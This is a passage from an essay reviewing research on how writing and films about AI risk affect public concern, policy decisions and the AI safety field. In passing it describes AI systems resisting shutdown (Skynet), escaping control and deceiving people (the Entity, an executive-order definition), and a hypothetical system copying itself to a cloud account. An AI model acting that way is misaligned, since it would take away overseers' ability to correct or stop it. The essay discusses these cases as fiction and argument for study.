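Social pressure should push everyone in a room the same way, but it could still produce the pattern in the table if newcomers felt it more. That is plausible, because they have less reason to trust their own judgement. The event was recorded, so researchers could test this by showing the video to people watching alone. If newcomers changed their views just as much, pressure from the room would not be the main cause.

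The adversarial collaboration makes it unlikely that the sceptics held to their views out of ignorance. But it can't show how often informed people change their minds, because the institute recruited only sceptics who had put the risk of extinction below 1% and worried participants whom it expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. This left out anyone whom the arguments had already brought to a view in between.

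Scientists in other fields who collaborate with their opponents don't often give up their views either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. These scientists could at least run studies together and see the results, whereas the forecasters were arguing about the year 2100, so they could rely only on each other's reasoning.

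The informed participants were more willing to respond to events. Three of the worried ones became less worried when governments began to take notice, and the sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous abilities. Their discussions ended in May 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI, so some of them may think differently now. The Forecasting Research Institute has since begun to track opinion over time. For its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public returned to a question the institute had first asked in summer 2025. Repeated forecasts like these can show whether sceptics change their minds as AI improves, even if nobody is arguing with them.

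## What happens when people read about AI risk?

People who read a short text about AI risk usually come away somewhat more worried. Researchers have nearly always measured this within minutes of reading, among people paid to take online surveys. They have used headlines, articles and very short stories, while writers on AI risk often produce long dialogues, novels and scenarios. Kestin and Soares note that there is comparatively little research on how audiences respond to arguments about AI risk. Almost all of the existing research measured persuasion, through readers' concern, estimates of the danger or support for a policy.

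### Estimates before and after reading

In 2023, Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns on threats to humanity, surveyed 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands for *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after they read an article or watched a video, such as a CNN item on Stephen Hawking's warnings. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles. As at the Harvard event, there was no control group, and some participants may have given the answer they thought was expected.

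Shorter texts produced a much smaller change in a 2024 poll of Americans. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, each participant in the main round read one of eleven brief arguments and estimated, before and after, the chance that very advanced AI would lead to extinction or a severe loss of human power. 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. On average, estimates rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from a starting average of 24%.

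The format of the question also affected people's estimates. They were substantially lower when people clicked on a range than when they typed a number or moved a slider, perhaps because a "less than 1%" button made a low answer look normal. Since the answer format can shift estimates this way, a rise of one or two points is weak evidence that anyone has reconsidered the subject.

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, although campaigners use it constantly. One possible reason, suggested by a reader of the poll, is that participants were told experts give extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%", when many had started with a higher estimate. Those who trusted the experts would therefore have had reason to lower theirs.

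In an earlier round with 40 people, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, often while saying they found the argument fairly compelling, and seven raised them. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. This fits the older finding that a message becomes less persuasive if it mentions objections without answering them. But people who lower their estimates after meeting a good objection may understand the subject better, and the poll gives no way to tell them from people who were put off by the mere presence of an objection.

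### One victim or many

Psychologists have often reported that people care more about one identified person in trouble than about many strangers. Most research on this identifiable victim effect concerns charity, where the effect is small. In 2016, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled the existing experiments and found a correlation of .05. In 2023, Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated one of the best-known experiments with about 1,000 people and did not find the effect.

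For *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward, Noetel and colleagues used ChatGPT to help write short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the use of AI to design chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading it.

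Concern rose after every story, and it rose more when the story had a single victim. The difference was 0.06 points on the concern scale, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.11. That is the gap we would see if about one reader in seventeen moved up one point and nobody else moved. It was statistically significant mainly because the sample was large.

Participants also rated the single-victim stories as more vivid. When the researchers adjusted for vividness and for how controllable the risk seemed, the remaining difference was 0.02 points and could easily be chance. They conclude that vividness explains the effect. That is plausible, but they did not vary vividness separately from the type of victim, and readers may call a story vivid because it worried them.

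None of the four subjects was an AI system escaping human control. Three were present-day harms that the researchers took from news reports. In the fourth, set in a hypothetical future, a nerve agent designed by AI harms someone, and the single-victim version of this was the most compelling story. This is somewhat encouraging for novelists, because the victim did not have to be real. But a nerve agent is a familiar kind of weapon, and readers can see why it is dangerous without a theory about what goals an AI might have. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that extinction is much harder to present through one person's story, since it would affect billions and has not happened.

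They say that they are not judging whether more concern would be good, and that the television series *Chernobyl* may have made people too afraid of nuclear power. Stories about a single victim can help either side, so by Scott Alexander's standard they are a symmetric method of persuasion. An opponent of AI regulation could write an equally vivid story about a girl who dies while officials delay a medicine that AI discovered.

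### Stories compared with factual texts

Both versions in that experiment were stories of a sort. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, compared a story about humanity gradually losing control with three other texts, on expert opinion, the tendency of AI systems to take goals literally, and an analogy for superintelligence. In this pilot study of 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, the story had the highest average score for increased concern, at 1.88, and the text on literal goals had the lowest, at 1.24.

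With about 25 readers for each text, chance could easily explain the differences (p = .18). The texts also made different arguments, so even if the story had clearly done better, that would not have shown that its form was the reason.

Wilson reports that 79% of participants became more concerned, but the survey only asked them afterward how the reading had affected them and didn't measure their concern beforehand. In the AI Impacts poll, which recorded an estimate before and after reading, only 20% raised their estimate. The two surveys used different texts and asked about different things, but the large gap suggests that people overstate how much a text has changed their minds when asked directly. Wilson also describes the impact on concern as moderate, citing an effect size of f = 0.228, but that figure measures how much the four texts differed from one another, not how much reading any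 of them changed people's views.

A much larger experiment on climate change compared stories and factual texts with more closely matched content. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, showed American parents two versions of the year 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. One group read a neutral report, and two others read letters written by GPT-4. In one set of letters, an invented person described living in each future. The other set seemed to come from the parent's own child and used details the parent had supplied about the child's name, age and home.

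Among the 1,654 parents in the main analysis, both kinds of letter increased empathy with people living in 2050, by 0.63 points for the stranger's letters and 0.54 for the child's. Neither increased support for a package of climate policies. On a seven-point scale, the differences from report readers were −0.01 and −0.05 points, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 0.2 points. The parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The share who did so was 3 and 4 percentage points higher among the letter readers, which could be chance, though the data are also compatible with an increase of up to about 10 points.

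The letters increased empathy, but they also unintentionally left their readers thinking the good future was less likely than readers of the report did, by 0.42 and 0.30 points. Powdthavee and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, so the finding needs to be replicated. An AI scenario that sets a good ending beside a bad one might also make the good ending seem less likely.

The main analysis excluded everyone who had not gone through both futures, which makes the comparison less secure. If the three groups began at about the same size, roughly 82% of the people given the report read both parts, compared with 64% and 59% in the two groups given letters. The parents who finished the letters may have cared more about the climate to begin with. That would have favoured the letters, which still showed no clear advantage. The figures also give a slight reason to doubt that people read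 stories more willingly than reports.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think that stories about superintelligence harmfully draw attention away from problems that AI already causes. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and urged people to discuss actual risks instead. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. An interviewee in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* says that the "wonderful stories" in books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this does not make it the greatest risk.

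Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk distracts the public from AI's present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

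The table shows how people who read about extinction differed from the control group. Because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, some results would look significant by chance, so they corrected for this. Differences marked "n.s." were not statistically significant after the correction.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
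| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (n.s.) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (n.s.) | +0.07 (n.s.) |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |

Warnings about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, and did not reliably reduce concern about anything else. In the first study, they also made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harms. Only the 0.42-point fall in the second study supports the critics, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The fall did not recur in the third study, where the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distracting effect is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

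The critics, however, were mostly worried that newspapers and legislators would spend less time on problems such as biased hiring software, which can happen even if people remain as concerned about them as ever. Parliamentary time and research budgets have fixed limits, while concern does not. An experiment with headlines can't show how politicians or editors divide their time. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants in the first two studies to rank outcomes, which is a little closer to that problem, but their article concentrates on the separate ratings.

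### Which warnings would people act on?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

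Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method measures relative appeal. Some message has to lose each round, even if the participant finds all four alarming, so existential risk could come last and still raise concern, which it did in Hoes and Gilardi's study. Nobody in the survey signed anything, so the results also don't show whether a message would lead people to act. In the focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but seldom connected their own prospects with political action, and often felt that retraining was up to them.

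Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could write on a theme. One of the mental health messages was the tiny story "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme. Three equally clumsy messages about extinction could have put extinction last, regardless of how people feel about it.

Trippenbach and colleagues have a campaigning interest. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They open their paper by arguing that the public must be mobilised. They take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious motive to make it look like a weak message. But an earlier Seismic survey had already given them reason to favour messages about jobs and relationships, and they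 wrote the messages they tested.

They explain the result by saying that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers that have no link to their own lives. The survey tested none of these explanations. They advise campaigning on everyday worries to build support for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. This could be very persuasive without teaching supporters why anyone thinks AI might escape human control.

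### A "Doomsday" packet and a survey of experts

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used longer texts. They mainly tested whether people see AI differently when writers describe it in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks" and "makes decisions". They edited the same explanatory articles into two versions and gave one or the other to 718 Americans. The version people read made little difference to how much their views changed from before reading to after.

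To check that reading could change opinions at all within one session, they gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from published articles about catastrophic risks and serious social harms. These readers became more negative about AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was about 147,000 to 1 in favour of a real change. It measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change.

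The readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe (a Bayes factor of about 37), but that result is less reliable because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the packet, always in the same order. The second set may itself have prompted more pessimistic answers. The packet clearly made readers' general view of AI more negative. But with only 97 readers, it is uncertain whether it persuaded them that humans might lose control of AI, which is the danger most arguments about AI risk are about.

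The packet may also have led participants to describe AI in more human terms. They used more of these terms after the packet than before when writing a few sentences about a conversation with a chatbot. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but their Bayes factor of 2.7 would usually count as weak evidence.

Experts' views seem harder to change. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and asked each to read one excerpt, taken from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Field chose Aschenbrenner's text as a vivid and emotional scenario of the near future. Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as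 "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly."

Concern rose very slightly, but Field could not distinguish the change from chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, far larger than almost any effect of reading a short text. The survey therefore shows little except that no excerpt greatly changed experts' opinions.

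Their comments are more informative about form. The experts found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. One objected to a text because it offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others disliked forecasts that extended a trend line into the future. A dramatic style may make readers like these trust an argument less.

Field suspects that many experts are sceptical because they do not know the arguments. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people), only 15% agreed that AIs can always be turned off, compared with 41% of other experts. But the sample included AI safety researchers, who know the term from their work, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration learned the arguments thoroughly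 and stayed sceptical, which counts against Field's explanation.

### Longer works and dated scenarios

None of these experiments used a whole novel, a feature film or AI 2027, and there appears to be no published trial of AI 2027. The closest is the test of Aschenbrenner's excerpt, which about 22 people read. Trippenbach and colleagues argue, without having tested it on readers, that AI 2027 is bound to feel unrealistic to most of the public because people have no intuition for the exponential growth it describes.

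The paper *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes another small experiment. In it, 42 members of a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half first imagined being the American president on the day advisers report a Chinese breakthrough in AI. This may have made them more hopeful about cooperation, though one might have expected the opposite. With about 20 people in each group, the result only justifies running a proper experiment.

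There is better evidence on whether an early date makes a prediction more alarming. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* summarises a March 2024 survey in which researchers told people that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060. Those who read the early dates were not significantly more alarmed than those who read 2060. An early date alone therefore does not seem to make predictions about jobs more alarming, but a full scenario still could, because a month-by-month story is much harder to ignore than a date in one paragraph.

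Greater length could strengthen or weaken a work's effect on readers. A novelist has hundreds of pages to make readers care about a character and see how one event leads to another, but readers also have more time to notice what is implausible.

### Did anyone test understanding?

No experiment described here asked readers to explain an argument for AI risk together with its best objection, or to apply the argument to a new case. Hou and colleagues tested comprehension after each article, but only to exclude careless readers, defined as those who got fewer than seven of nine questions right. AI Impacts asked people whether they understood the argument they had read, but the drug experiment showed that such self-reports are a poor substitute for a test.

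The AI Impacts poll came close, almost by accident, to testing whether people can recognise a weak argument. One of its eleven arguments was a decoy. The pollsters introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling. It was also the third worst at raising their estimates of the risk, so two of the genuine arguments did worse.

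With around 45 readers for each argument, the exact order means little, but the decoy should still have come last by a wide margin, and it didn't. Readers may have been judging whether the claim was true. AI can obviously make music, so the statement is convincing, but it gives no reason to expect a catastrophe. A reader who doesn't separate the truth of a claim from its relevance will have trouble with any argument about AI risk, whatever its form.

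Ratings from Hoes and Gilardi's third study suggest a similar problem. Participants rated the impact of an existential catastrophe, if it happened, about as high as the impact of immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Few people who were thinking of everyone dying would rate the two equally. The participants may have pictured something milder, or used the upper end of the scale for anything bad.

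The most direct evidence about readers' understanding concerns what AI is. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) asked people to define AI in their own words before and after reading one of several short explanations. Afterwards, 21% said their understanding had changed. After the two best explanations, people were more likely to understand that AI detects patterns in data and less likely to focus on it as sentient or conscious. Researchers could test a story about AI risk in the same way, by asking people before and after they read it why an AI system might resist being switched off. Some would probably answer that it wants to live, as Ruth assumed in the dialogue with Omar, and the second set of answers would show whether the story had corrected that idea or encouraged it.

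## Has science fiction changed what the public and governments think of AI?

Most people see intelligent machines in films long before they read an argument about AI risk. These films have given the public many of the images it uses to talk about AI, but there is little experimental evidence that they have changed what most people think of it. A film once prompted an American president to ask a useful question about computer security, but the evidence that a film similarly influenced Joe Biden on AI is much weaker.

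### Experiments with viewers

Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of exploiting fears from Hollywood films. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), which they summarised for the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about these weapons and checked whether the term "killer robots" affected the answers. They also showed people a list of popular science-fiction films and series and asked which they had seen. Half answered this question before the ones about weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards.

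Neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the reminder strengthened opposition only among the most devoted fans. When people explained their fears in their own words, they mostly gave moral and tactical objections, and few mentioned films.

The order of the questions varied, so the effect of the reminder on fans is experimental evidence, but it comes from a small part of the sample. If a tenth of the participants were devoted fans, the comparison would involve about 50 fans in each half of the sample. The experiment also tested the effect of remembering films, not watching them. People who have known about the Terminator since childhood may not need reminding, so the result can't rule out that decades of such films have made everyone more wary.

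In another experiment, reported in *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 29 students a whole film, *Robot & Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief makes friends with a robot carer. Another 27 watched a film with no robots, about a man who says he has built a time machine. The students who saw the robot film felt they had a clearer idea of what such robots could do for elderly people, by a full point on a five-point scale. The difference was almost the same two weeks later.

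The students who saw the film were not reliably more willing to use a robot. Their average willingness was 0.16 points higher, but with so few students the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds. Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect, in which the film gave students a clearer idea of the robot. Students with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted better with their own values, and those students were more willing to use one. The experiment tested only the first step. The other two are correlations among students' answers, and someone who already liked robots might have given high ratings throughout.

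The clearer idea is one of the few signs in this research that a film about intelligent machines helped people understand anything, but it is self-reported. Students rated statements such as "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people" but were not asked to name any chores.

The largest effects come from fiction unrelated to AI. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments with 272 adults and more than 700 students. In the first, some participants read an extract from *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent*, in which young heroes rebel against a cruel elite, and then watched scenes from the film version. They were about eight percentage points more likely to say that political violence could be justified than participants who were shown neither text nor film.

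The other two experiments tested alternative explanations. Violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films had no significant effect, so violence on screen was probably not the cause. Real news reports and footage of protests in Thailand also had little effect, while the dystopian story again produced a difference of seven to eight points. The real and fictional material differed in much more than whether it was true, so this result doesn't show that fiction persuades more than fact. For example, young Americans may care less about a dispute in Thailand than about a heroine they have just been cheering for.

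Jones and Paris found no evidence that dystopian fiction made people more apathetic or less trusting of politics, although many critics expect it to. Participants seem to have been influenced less by the general gloom than by a specific lesson from the plot, that it is acceptable to fight unjust rulers. This makes it hard to predict what viewers would learn from a frightening film about AI. If a few people beat the machine at the end, viewers might conclude that AI is dangerous, or that people would defeat it.

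### Why surveys of science-fiction viewers are hard to interpret

Most of the other evidence is correlational. Brewer and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found that Americans who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI. But the heavy viewers in Young and Carpenter's study were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Both findings could be true, since someone can support AI in general and still not want it to decide whom to kill.

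In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, those who watched more science fiction were also more in favour of two technologies that do not exist yet: uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable. Yet screenwriters often present mind uploading as a nightmare. In one episode of *Black Mirror*, a man imprisons copies of people's minds as servants. If viewers simply absorbed such warnings about uploading, frequent viewers should have been less keen on it.

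One possibility is that even a frightening film makes a technology seem exciting and achievable. Another is that people who already like technology choose to watch films about it. Suppose 100 technology enthusiasts and 100 other people answer a survey, and watching science fiction has no effect on anyone's opinion. Among the enthusiasts, 60% watch it regularly and 70% support AI. Among the others, 20% watch it regularly and 40% support AI. Of the 80 regular viewers, 50 (63%) will support AI, compared with 60 (50%) of the 120 people who don't watch regularly. Support will be about 13 points higher among regular viewers, even though the films changed no one's opinion.

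The 2024 survey reduced this problem by adjusting for age, education, income, politics and how closely people followed news about science and technology, which is a partial measure of enthusiasm. The link with watching science fiction remained for most questions. But someone can love imagining the future without following the news, so some of the link may still come from interests that people had before they watched anything. None of these surveys shows whether viewers understood the technologies better.

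### What people borrow from films

Films may affect which futures people can imagine more than which ones they expect. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, all studying non-technical subjects. They asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future involving AI and robots, and asked separately what the students expected to happen.

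Fifty of the 60 students interviewed brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it. To describe a bad future, about a third of the students named a film, such as *The Matrix*, and assumed the interviewer knew what they meant. The students described good futures more vaguely, mentioning better healthcare or a robot to wash the dishes. A few explained this by saying that a story needs conflict, which a world where everyone is happy lacks.

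Only two of the students called science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. The rest mostly thought that films exaggerate problems that could be real, and that anything like the worst of these problems was 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films too negative.

Half the interviews took place before ChatGPT appeared and half after. In the later ones, students relied less on films and more on their own use of AI, and talked more about misinformation and job losses. Some thought ChatGPT made the films look more plausible, while others thought it showed how exaggerated they were.

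These interviews can show how people use films when they talk about AI, but not what the same students would have thought without the films. Such a comparison might be impossible anyway, since one student who had never seen *The Terminator* still felt influenced by it.

### Ronald Reagan and WarGames

The most famous story of a film changing policy is about *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The story comes from *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016), a *New York Times* article based on interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about arms talks with the Soviet Union, he described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. He then asked General John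 Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether something like this could really happen. A week later Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think".

Reagan signed the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) on 17 September 1984, fifteen months after his question. An apparent draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), is dated 1 September 1983 in the CIA's archive. If that date is right, officials had a text within three months of the question. This fits Kaplan's account, but it doesn't show when they began work.

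Others were also pushing for better computer security. Willis Ware, a computer scientist, had warned since 1967 that a network is only as secure as its weakest part. In the summer of 1983, the FBI caught a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. That October, Congress's auditors, the GAO, testified that the government needed a comprehensive policy on computer security, according to a summary of *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* (1983). *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, an undated version of the directive, mentions a "hostile intelligence threat", which means foreign spies rather than curious teenagers.

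*WarGames* may also have contributed to some of this other pressure. Congressman Dan Glickman, whose subcommittee investigated computer security that autumn, opened its hearings with a clip from the film.

There is good evidence that the film prompted Reagan's question and that the question led to an official review. This probably brought the directive forward, though that is less certain. There is no good reason to think the United States would have lacked such a policy without the film. The many retellings of the story, including New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*, mostly repeat Kaplan and so add little independent support. Walter Parkes, one of the film's writers, learned of the connection only when Kaplan interviewed him, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Screenwriter Walter Parkes on how fiction can inspire change*.

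The film passed on expert knowledge, since its writers had consulted Ware. BRG's *Nervous System* recounts that Ware told them the risks in their plot were very real. Reagan also didn't have to trust the film, because he asked Vessey to check it. The story may have persuaded him to worry, but Vessey's answer gave him a better reason to act.

*WarGames* also shows a danger closer to AI risk. The armed forces give a computer control of their missiles because human officers hesitated to launch them. The directive dealt with protecting information and did not settle how much a computer should decide.

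### Joe Biden and Mission: Impossible

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The Associated Press reported that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film, an AI called the Entity escapes its makers' control and tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who had watched it with Biden, told the AP that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

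Reed's remark implies that Biden was probably worried about AI before he saw the film, so it hardly supports the popular version, in which the film led to the order. The timing also counts against that version. Biden had met the heads of leading AI companies in May. The film opened in July, and nine days later the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies and said it was already developing an executive order. By then, ChatGPT had been public for eight months, and hundreds of AI scientists and executives had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

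Reed said Biden was also influenced by seeing fake images of himself and his dog, and by hearing how software could copy a voice from a few seconds of recording.

The order does resemble the film's plot in one place, where its definition of a powerful model includes one that could evade human control through deception. AI safety researchers had already been writing about that danger for years, so the drafters didn't need to get the idea from the film. The film may have made the danger more vivid to Biden, but there is no good evidence that it changed what the order said or when he signed it.

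### Matt Hancock and Contagion

There is better testimony of fiction influencing policy from outside AI. *Contagion* (2011) follows a deadly pandemic, and near the end the authorities hold a lottery to decide who gets the vaccine first. In February 2021, Matt Hancock, then Britain's health secretary, told the radio station LBC that the film had influenced his approach to COVID-19 vaccines. He had learned from it that the greatest strain would come after a vaccine existed, when people argued over who should have it. He said he had therefore insisted on ordering enough for every adult and had asked early for advice on who should go first. He also said the film was not his main source of advice.

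Unlike either of the American stories, this one has the decision-maker's own account of particular choices. However, Hancock gave it when the vaccination programme was going well and he had good reason to present his decisions as far-sighted. Scientific advisers were also pressing for large early orders, other rich countries were competing for the same doses, and Britain had just had shortages of masks and tests. A specialist taskforce negotiated the contracts. The film probably helped Hancock think about the problem, but it is unclear whether he would have ordered less without it.

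As with *WarGames*, the writer had consulted experts, and Hancock could check the film's lesson with his own staff. Films made without such advice can be just as gripping, and a minister watching one has little way to tell the difference. We also rarely hear about officials who watched a film about a rogue computer and changed nothing, so we can learn little from a few striking cases about how often films affect policy.

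### The campaign against killer robots

One might expect campaigners to make full use of such films. Human Rights Watch titled its 2012 report on autonomous weapons *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*, and the coalition that formed the next year called itself the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) draws on Carpenter's in-depth interviews with leading advocates and observation of the campaign's main events.

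The campaigners sometimes used films themselves. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, published a piece called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" in February 2014, just after a remake of the film came out. But in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter notes that journalists and independent bloggers made most of the science-fiction comparisons. She also noticed that people on opposing sides joked about films to calm arguments and to remind each other of what they had in common.

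An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that public support for a ban was the same whether or not the question called the weapons "killer robots". She concludes that the campaign drew on fears people already had, although the term seemed to affect press coverage. The film-like name has probably brought the campaign more attention than new supporters. That attention still matters when a small coalition is trying to get a subject onto the agenda of the United Nations, where most decision-makers are diplomats.

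### The Terminator image

Campaigners on AI risk have less reason to welcome such attention. The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce risks from advanced technology, has complained that press coverage of its work always showed the Terminator. In its guide to common myths about AI, the institute criticises such articles for suggesting that researchers fear machines will become conscious, turn evil or march around as armed robots.

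Each of these ideas makes the danger easier to dismiss. A viewer who thinks the AI has to hate people can reasonably ask why anyone would build one that does, and a viewer who pictures metal soldiers will wonder how an AI would get a factory to make them. Anyone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it becomes conscious will be reassured as long as it seems unconscious. Yet the delivery company's system in the made-up scenario copied itself to a cloud account without hatred, soldiers or consciousness.

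The films get some things right. In *Terminator 2*, the military AI Skynet attacks after its frightened operators try to switch it off, which is close to the argument that a misaligned system would resist shutdown. But they try this after Skynet becomes self-aware, which the film dates to 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997. Viewers may easily conclude that self-awareness causes the resistance, and so remember that an AI might resist shutdown but misunderstand why.

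Menadue (2017), in *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact*, argues that the Terminator can help the debate about autonomous weapons. That is plausible, because the film and the debate are both about machines that kill without a human order. The image is still misleading about the weapons' appearance, since most look more like drones or missiles than humanoid robots. The film is less relevant to AI risk in general, where the difficult questions are about how developers train a system and whether they can correct it later.

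A familiar image helps people grasp an unfamiliar subject quickly, but it also gives sceptics an easy way to dismiss it. Someone can answer a careful argument about shutdown by saying that it sounds like *The Terminator*, without finding a flaw in the argument. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble film plots. They inferred this from students discounting films as exaggerated, and did not test it. If they are right, an image that attracts readers to an article could also make them take its argument less seriously.

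They would like to see more detailed stories about good futures, and cite as an example the Future of Life Institute's short story contests, whose entries are set in a plausible and positive 2045. Such stories could give people something to aim for, which the students in Budapest found hard to imagine. The stories would do less to correct the popular picture of how AI might go wrong.

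## How far did fiction shape the AI safety field?

Fiction gave AI safety researchers some of their earliest pictures of the problem and brought a number of them into the field. Most who have described how this happened say a story made them curious or ambitious, and they encountered the serious arguments about AI later. Nearly all the evidence is personal testimony or surveys, which can show that fiction led some people into the field but not how many of them would not have joined without it.

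### Butler, Čapek and the first warnings

Samuel Butler's "Darwin among the Machines", an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, argued that machines were evolving much faster than people and would one day rule them. Butler repeated the argument in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country whose people have destroyed their machines after reading a treatise on the danger.

In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, borrowed the picture of machines taking control from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, but gave separate reasons for believing it. He expected thinking machines to outstrip people quickly, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and concluded that they would at some stage take control.

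Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in a 1960 article in *Science* that a machine might do exactly what people had asked for instead of what they wanted. He illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and get it as compensation when a machine kills their son at work. Researchers still explain misalignment with stories of this kind.

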